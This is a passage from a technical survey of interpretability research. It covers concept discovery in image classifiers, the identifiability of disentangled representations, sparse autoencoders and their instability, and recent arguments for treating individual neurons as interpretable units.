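A cluster can hold a piece of an image only once, so a piece that shows both fur and snow has to go into one cluster or the other. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, avoid this by describing each piece as a mixture. They cut rectangular crops from the images, which spares them the grey filling around ACE's irregular pieces, and collect the network's activations for all the crops in a table $A$. Then they look for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is as close to $A$ as possible:

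$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. No amount can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other. A heat map shows where in the image each concept occurs. If a concept looks like a mixture of different things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the calculation on an earlier layer, which splits the concept into finer ones.

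To test whether the explanations are useful, Fel and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers. Participants first studied images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images without one. A comparison group had no explanations at all. There were three tasks: telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that had picked up a bias; classifying leaves, which is hard for people without training; and telling kit foxes from red foxes, where the classifier's mistakes are hard to understand. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over three sessions:

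| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map) | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT did best by a wide margin on the biased wolf classifier, where the explanation only had to reveal one simple rule. On the leaves, it barely beat the better heat maps. On the foxes, people who had studied CRAFT's concepts predicted the classifier's answers at about chance level, and did worse than people who had seen no explanation. None of the nine methods in the study beat having no explanation on this task. The wolf result is still strong evidence that learned parts can give people true information about a model, because a merely plausible explanation would not have helped them predict its answers on new images.

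The finer concepts were also somewhat easier to recognise. Participants saw five crops and had to pick out the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Those without a background in machine learning succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the finer ones. For experts, the figures were 70% and 75%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Fel and colleagues mention in passing that the factorisation is generally not unique. Suppose one activation responds to fur and another to snow, and two crops produce the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then

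$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products are exact, and in each the left matrix holds the amounts and the right one holds the concepts. In the first, the concepts are fur and snow, and each crop contains some of both. In the second, the concepts are "mostly fur" and "mostly snow", and each crop contains only one.

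More data could rule out the second set of concepts. A crop of fur alone has the activations (1, 0), which that set could produce only with a negative amount of "mostly snow". If the data included both pure fur and pure snow, only the first set would remain possible, up to order and scale. The same question of uniqueness applies to sparse autoencoders, which much recent work uses to split activations in a similar way.

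### When more data cannot help

In other cases, no amount of data decides between two sets of parts. Imagine pictures of a disc whose size and brightness vary independently. Let $z_1$ be the size and $z_2$ the brightness, each measured from its average, and let both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

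A large, bright disc with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ has $u = 1.41$ and $v = 0$. A large, dim disc with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$ has $u = 0$ and $v = 1.41$. Raising $u$ makes the disc larger and brighter, while raising $v$ makes it larger and dimmer.

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

and because $u^2+v^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, the density of $u$ and $v$ has exactly the same form. So $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables. Any program that draws discs from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to start from $u$ and $v$, by first computing $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt2$. The two programs produce the same pictures equally often. Every collection of pictures therefore has the same probability under both, and a billion more pictures would not favour either pair.

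Most people would call size and brightness the real parts. They may be right, but their reason comes from what they already know about discs, not from the pictures.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem isn't limited to the normal distribution. A representation is disentangled if each of its entries changes with only one of the factors that generated the data. Their theorem assumes that there are at least two factors, that they vary continuously, and that they are independent, so that their density is a product:

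$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1.$$

Then there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor in $z$. A learner given only the data cannot determine whether they were generated from $z$ or from $f(z)$, so the parts it finds will be entangled in at least one of the two cases.

One such function uses the normal distribution. Suppose size and brightness are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The function converts each value to the point on the bell curve with the same share of values below it, applies the rotation from above, and converts the results back. For example, the pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.99, 0), then (0.70, 0.70), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new quantities are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but each mixes size with brightness.

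The theorem is about arbitrary ways of generating data, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that an algorithm can exploit. To test whether current algorithms exploit it, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. They compared six methods, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. Since they knew the true factors, such as shape and position, they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

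On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random starting point, so a run with a bad setting and a lucky start could beat one with a good setting and an unlucky start. No quantity that can be computed without knowing the true factors reliably identified the lucky runs. Settings that had worked well on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another set only 59% of the time, and 55% if the measure of disentanglement also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

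The experiments show that an analyst who runs one of these methods once, on data whose factors nobody knows, has little reason to expect a second run to give the same parts. All six methods were variants of the same kind of autoencoder, so other algorithms might do better.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

The parts are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible set, apart from order and scale. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, work out such assumptions for a network that is already trained. They suppose that $K$ components generated each image and that the network's activations are a weighted mixture of them, $e = Dz$, where $D$ is a matrix that can be inverted. This already rules out the detour through the bell curve, because a matrix can rotate and stretch the components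 but not bend their scales. The remaining task is to undo $D$, and they give four sets of assumptions under which this is possible:

| Method | Assumption about the components | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | uncorrelated, all with different variances | stores them at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | independent, at most one of them normal | any invertible mixture |
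| Disjoint mechanisms | each changes different pixels | ignores changes that no component causes |
| Independent mechanisms | their effects on the pixels are orthogonal, and the effects' relative strength varies between images | ignores changes that no component causes |

Principal component analysis finds directions that are uncorrelated. If size had a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1, then $u$ and $v$ would have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so the method would not return them. If the variances were equal, the covariance would be zero, and the method could not distinguish $u$ and $v$ from size and brightness.

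Independent component analysis has the stronger requirement that knowing one part should reveal nothing about another. Suppose size and brightness are both evenly spread between −1 and 1. When $u$ has its highest value, both must be 1, so $v$ must be 0. Since $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated but not independent, the method rules them out. It fails for normal variables because their rotations are also independent, so the theorem allows at most one normal variable.

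Real components often depend on each other. The colours of a bird's wings and head go together, and jack-o'-lanterns usually appear in the dark. The last two methods therefore rely on which pixels each component changes rather than how often components occur together. If one component changes only the left half of a picture and another only the right half, any mixture of the two changes both halves, so the disjoint-mechanisms method rules it out.

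Requiring orthogonal effects is a weaker condition. Two components may change the same pixels, as long as the products of their effects on each pixel add up to zero. If $z_1$ changes one pixel and $z_2$ changes another equally strongly, then the rotated components $u$ and $v$ change the two pixels by $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. These products also add up to zero, so the rotated pair meets the condition too. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky that could be divided into left and right halves or upper and lower halves. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the relative strength of the components' effects differs between two images, because then no mixture of the components can have orthogonal effects in both.

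The methods recovered the components perfectly in artificial pictures that met the assumptions exactly, and failed where the theory predicted they would. In more realistic tests, the assumptions held only roughly. Leemann and colleagues trained autoencoders on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes in which two properties were correlated, and scored the recovered parts from 0 to 1. When floor and background colours were correlated, the parts one autoencoder learned on its own scored 0.50. Independent component analysis raised this to 0.57, and the disjoint-mechanisms method raised it to 0.64. The best score across the twelve combinations of autoencoder and correlated properties was 0.75.

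No method was best in every case. In a classifier trained on uncorrelated components, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.37. When the colours were correlated, independent component analysis scored 0.31 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.39. So an analyst has to know something about the components, such as whether they are correlated, before choosing a method to find them.

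The assumption about pixels is also doubtful for many parts that people care about. Changing a photograph's overall brightness changes every pixel, so brightness can't be disjoint from any other part. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet their conditions. When they applied the disjoint-mechanisms method to a bird classifier, the first part ran from black birds to white ones and correlated strongly with the dataset's label "primary color: white". But nobody knows the true components of bird photographs, so the team could compare the parts only with properties that people had chosen to label.

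Extra information can replace some of these assumptions. Locatello and colleagues mention images that come in groups or in time order, as in a video. Other researchers use an additional observed variable, or pairs of images that differ in only a few components. Two pictures of the same disc under different lamps would settle the rotation example, because only brightness differs between them, while $u$ and $v$ both change. But the person who arranged the pair chose to keep the size fixed, and so had already chosen size as a part.

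### Similarity also depends on a choice

Clustering puts similar things together, but somebody still has to decide which properties count towards similarity. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 shows that without this decision, any two different things are as similar as any other two.

Take two swans, $A$ and $B$, and a duckling, $C$. Suppose that every set of these animals counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to the set. There are eight:

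$$\varnothing,\; \{A\},\; \{B\},\; \{C\},\; \{A,B\},\; \{A,C\},\; \{B,C\},\; \{A,B,C\}.$$

The two swans share exactly two properties, $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,B,C\}$. The duckling also shares two with each swan: $\{A,C\}$ and $\{A,B,C\}$ with swan $A$, and $\{B,C\}$ and $\{A,B,C\}$ with swan $B$. Each pair also lacks two properties, so counting those changes nothing. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, so the duckling is always as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other.

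It may well be right that "white" and "long-necked" are real properties and $\{A,C\}$ is not, but this is a judgement about which properties matter, and it cannot be made by counting. ACE bases this judgement on the network's responses. It treats two pieces of an image as similar if a certain layer responds to them similarly, so a different layer would give different clusters. This is a reasonable choice for explaining that network, since the similarities it uses are part of what one wants to know, though it is less clear that a reader will see the same similarities.

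People don't seem to start with a fixed list of features either. The psychologists Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut argue in *The Development of Features in Object Concepts* (1998) that people create new features when a task requires distinctions that their existing ones can't make. In one supporting experiment, people learned to sort pictures of invented "Martian cells" into three categories. One category had a certain blob, another had a different blob, and the third had both blobs joined. People who learned the third category first tended to treat the joined shape as a single part, while those who learned it last treated it as two. Everyone learned the same categories, so the difference came from the order in which they learned them.

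People may not have created anything new to vision, because they can build any such shape out of edges and curves they could already see. This matters little for explanations, because nobody in the experiment sorted cells by listing edges, and an explanation in terms of edges would have been no use to them. If the argument that people create features is right, a search for the one correct list of human features would fail even with unlimited data about people.

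### Parts that a particular person can name

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) conclude that a part is interpretable only relative to a particular person, so they define interpretability by comparing the machine's parts with that person's concepts. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

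Their test is a game of transferring names. The person has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as size and brightness, and watches the machine's parts while turning one knob at a time. If they can tell which part belongs to which knob, they can give it the same name. Formally, each machine part $M_j$ has to satisfy

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $H_{\pi(j)}$ is a single concept of the person's and $N_j$ is random noise. In addition, $M_j$ must on average either always rise or always fall as the concept increases. Marconato and colleagues call parts that meet both conditions aligned.

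This settles the rotation example in favour of size and brightness, at least for a person who has those concepts. Changing the size changes both $u$ and $v$, so neither can be called "size". The second condition also makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. For example, a part might depend only on temperature but have the value 0.3 at 10 degrees, 0.9 at 20 and 0.1 at 30. This part is perfectly disentangled, but a reader would struggle to use it.

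Marconato and colleagues relax the definition to allow mixing within a block of related concepts. For example, if the machine describes an object's position by distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical coordinates, each machine part mixes two of the person's concepts, but most people could follow the conversion. A rotation like the one from $z_1$ and $z_2$ to $u$ and $v$ is harmless if the two quantities are coordinates, but confusing if they are the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky.

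But somebody has to say which mixtures a reader can follow, and the mathematics covers only the easy cases. Marconato and colleagues concede that the answer depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits, that only user studies can settle it, and that no single definition is likely to satisfy everyone.

The basic definition also rejects some parts that people understand well. Suppose a score is highest at normal body temperature and falls with both fever and hypothermia. A nurse would recognise it immediately, but it isn't aligned with "temperature" because it neither always rises nor always falls with temperature. The score would pass if someone added "normal temperature" to the nurse's concepts. The verdict therefore depends on how someone writes down those concepts, so the original problem of choosing parts remains, but now applies to the reader's concepts instead of the model.

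The knobs are also hard to build. One can change the size of a computer-drawn disc, but nobody can make a photographed car sportier while keeping everything else the same. In practice researchers would use labelled images instead, and Marconato and colleagues themselves warn that the labellers may have used a familiar word differently from the explanation's reader.

They also claim that alignment rules out leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something else. This follows from the definition, since an aligned part depends on only one concept. But they also say that zero leakage, measured by how well the concepts predict a label they should be unrelated to, proves that the concepts contain no information about the factors behind that label. This seems to be a mistake. If the label depends only on whether an object is on the left or the right, a "shape" score that also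 records the object's height in the picture would not help to predict it. The measured leakage would be zero, although the score carries information about position. A result of zero therefore shows only that the concepts don't help to predict the labels that were tested.

Alignment also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, a question Marconato and colleagues set aside. A separate explainer could output a perfectly aligned score for "stripes" even if the classifier it explains doesn't use stripes at all.

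If Schyns and his colleagues are right, the person's concepts also change with practice. Someone who spends an afternoon looking at ACE's three ocean surfaces may come to see them as three different things and name them. A part that failed the test before would then pass it, even though the network had not changed.

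## Neurons and learned features: parts inside the network

A trained network is already divided into neurons, so researchers don't have to learn these parts from data. In a language model, the neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers that carry information from one token to another. Each neuron computes one number for each token. Early research found neurons that matched recognisable things, but other neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known one, in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

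Neurons in language models looked even less promising. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also recalls starting a project at OpenAI in which about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

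### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n.$$

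Here $x$ is a list of $n$ activations, $f_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. For any one input, most of the $a_j$ are zero.

Two neurons can hold five concepts this way if the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. To check for a concept, a later layer can measure how far the activations point in its direction. If one concept is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and no other reading is above 0.31. But if two non-neighbouring concepts are both present at that strength, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the absent concept between them gets 0.62. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". So superposition works only if few concepts are present at a time. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since five concepts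 have to share two neurons.

If the hypothesis is right, the parts to look for are the directions $f_j$, and the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activations into a much longer list $z$ with one entry for each latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ by the value of its latent and adds up the results. Each column is therefore a guess at one of the directions $f_j$. Training minimises the average of

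$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most latents to zero, and the analyst sets $\lambda$ to choose how much error to accept for more sparsity. The columns are usually fixed at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

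SAEs have too many latents for people to name by hand. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, have 73,728 latents, 32 for each activation. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts in which a latent is active and have the model write a description of the latent. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active in other texts.

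### Missing parts and compound parts

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find all the features of a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that a list of all the features might let people check safety properties, such as whether a model will ever lie. The hope assumes there is one correct list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the units on such a list canonical, meaning that they are unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none of them divides into smaller units).

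To test completeness, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Their method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks whether the smaller SAE then reconstructs the activations better. If so, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grows, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice, and the new latent has to replace similar latents instead of being added alongside them.

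There are too many combinations to test, so Leask and colleagues sort the latents by decoder direction. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches have a cosine of about 0.3. In texts where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

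Adding latents reduces the error by less and less. On GPT-2, the error was 2.72 with 768 latents, 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. The remaining error can greatly reduce the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation built from the latents alone would leave out whatever accounts for that lost performance.

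Larger SAEs also had latents that each resembled several latents of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

Although the network represents only six things, training favors the nine latents if the dictionary has room for them, because they give a lower loss. Let $c$ be the direction for "blue" and $s$ the direction for "square", both of length 1 and perpendicular, and let a blue square produce the activations $x = c + s$. With six latents, "blue" and "square" are both active with a value of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. With nine, only "blue square" is active, with the direction $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about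 $1.41\lambda$. Both SAEs rebuild the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty.

An explanation with nine latents, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, has no entry for "blue". An analyst who wants to know whether the model relies on colour would have to notice that three of the latents share a colour. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary would need 200 latents to represent them separately or 10,000 to represent every combination. The analyst picks the size of the dictionary, so this choice can determine what kind of parts appear in the explanation.

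To see whether real latents are compounds like this, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 meta-latents and describes each latent with an average of four meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

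This is good evidence that many latents share something a reader can name, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than a sum of these ingredients, since the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. The meta-latents may not be atomic either. They closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and "scientist" could presumably be divided into "person" and "science". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

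### The same data with a different seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same texts in the same order but different seeds. They matched the latents of the two SAEs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. With SAEs of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

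Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many latents found in only one run had poor descriptions, but some had good ones, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single run is likely to miss some parts that people could understand. The SAEs were more alike after longer training and less alike with larger dictionaries. SAEs trained with the penalty on $|z_j|$ matched each other more closely than TopK SAEs did.

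Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a more encouraging result. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in another run about 75% of the time. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These results are hard to compare directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary size differ and only the decoder directions had to match here.

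The stable latents also contributed far more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents of each kind and measured how much worse both became. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them, but the reconstruction and predictions still worsened far less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, which suggests that unstable latents often respond to fragments of words.

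Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Similarly, the disc's size and brightness could be replaced by two mixtures of them. The data determine the region but not which axes describe it.

A latent can be stable without being one of the model's own parts. All 96 SAEs had the same training objective, and if an objective favours "blue square" over "blue", it will do so in every run.

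### Latents in untrained networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so any concepts that an SAE finds in it must come from somewhere else. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of similar size. Then they trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the descriptions.

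In many cases, especially with the larger models, latents from randomised networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores were close to chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained model but gave each token a new random code every time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text itself. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find accurately described latents such as "the word *lion*".

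The latents of the trained and randomised networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. In the randomised networks, each latent tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The problem is also smaller outside language. Heap and colleagues cite research on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

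In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) see this as part of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time reported regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. According to Méloux and colleagues, feature attribution and even some causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives.

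Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one control and froze the encoder in another. In a third, they let the decoder directions move only slightly. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely one can edit the model's behaviour through the latents.

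The third control is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even this limited movement allows a lot of learning. The control is still useful, because a measure that hardly changes when the directions are mostly random cannot be used to establish that the directions are right.

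They also tested SAEs on artificial activations that they built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other designs still found almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well when most of its parts are wrong, even if the superposition hypothesis is true by design.

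### The return to neurons

These results made neurons look better by comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers had dismissed neurons too early. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units responsible for one behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their average values.

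Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of an MLP layer, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring the units, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so the circuits were as small as those made of SAE latents.

They suspect that neurons work better because the network treats each one separately. This separate treatment also means that neurons don't have the problem with the disc. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and the network applies ReLU to each, which gives 1 and 0. The rotation that mixed size and brightness turns the inputs into 0 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Applying ReLU along the rotated axes therefore changes the computation,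 whereas an SAE's reconstruction can be equally good with different axes.

A trained network's definition therefore fixes its set of neurons. Two people who open the same file find the same neurons in the same order, whatever random seed they use. But a different network could produce the same outputs with different neurons, such as one in which two copies replace a single neuron and each contributes half as much.

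Neurons are also complete by construction, at least for the MLP layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along. In models like Llama, the output of an MLP layer is exactly the sum

$$\sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its vector. The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but there is no reconstruction error. The attention layers are not made of such neurons, so a list of neurons does not cover everything that the model computes.

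It is harder to say whether neurons are atomic, because each neuron's value in the network is one number, but a reader may not be able to interpret it as a single idea.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Arora and colleagues offer some evidence that neurons can stand for ideas. They asked a version of Llama "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

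The six groups match those that other researchers had found in a different model using learned features. This match alone is not very strong evidence, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew the earlier result. The interventions are more convincing, although intervening on the "state" group did not change the model's top answer.

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that had supplied the best-known polysemantic neurons and whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were mostly interpretable too. Neurons in the small networks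 stood for broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were responsible, one would expect small networks to pack unrelated things together.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

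The second choice can affect whether a neuron counts as polysemantic. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and considers it harmless, because each step leads to something related. Someone who knew this history would probably agree that the neuron has one job, but someone who saw only the texts that activate it might reasonably call it polysemantic.

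*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, therefore judges a neuron mainly by its role in the network. The researchers examine which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, and they group activations with similar roles into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

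AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a description as vague as "American states" would separate texts about Colorado from random ones. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

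Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. They read a neuron's vector with the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that finds a direction inside the model for each token in its vocabulary. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

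One of their examples is a neuron in Llama that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not include the name, which suggests that some neurons looked confusing because researchers had described their inputs rather than their effect on the model's output.

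"John" is less clearly a concept. The saint and the program share only a name, so an explanation that cites the "John" neuron would be faithful, but a reader could not learn from it which of the two the model was representing. Many neurons could therefore group things by spelling rather than meaning even when the rate of unrelated contributions is low.

The three projects also measure different things. Cammarata asks what function a pole has, Tigges and colleagues ask what role a neuron plays among other neurons, and Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron writes. All three find more order than researchers expected in 2023, but a neuron could count as atomic by one standard and not by another. Poles and modes are both parts of a neuron, so even researchers who defend the neuron as a unit do not always treat it as the smallest one.

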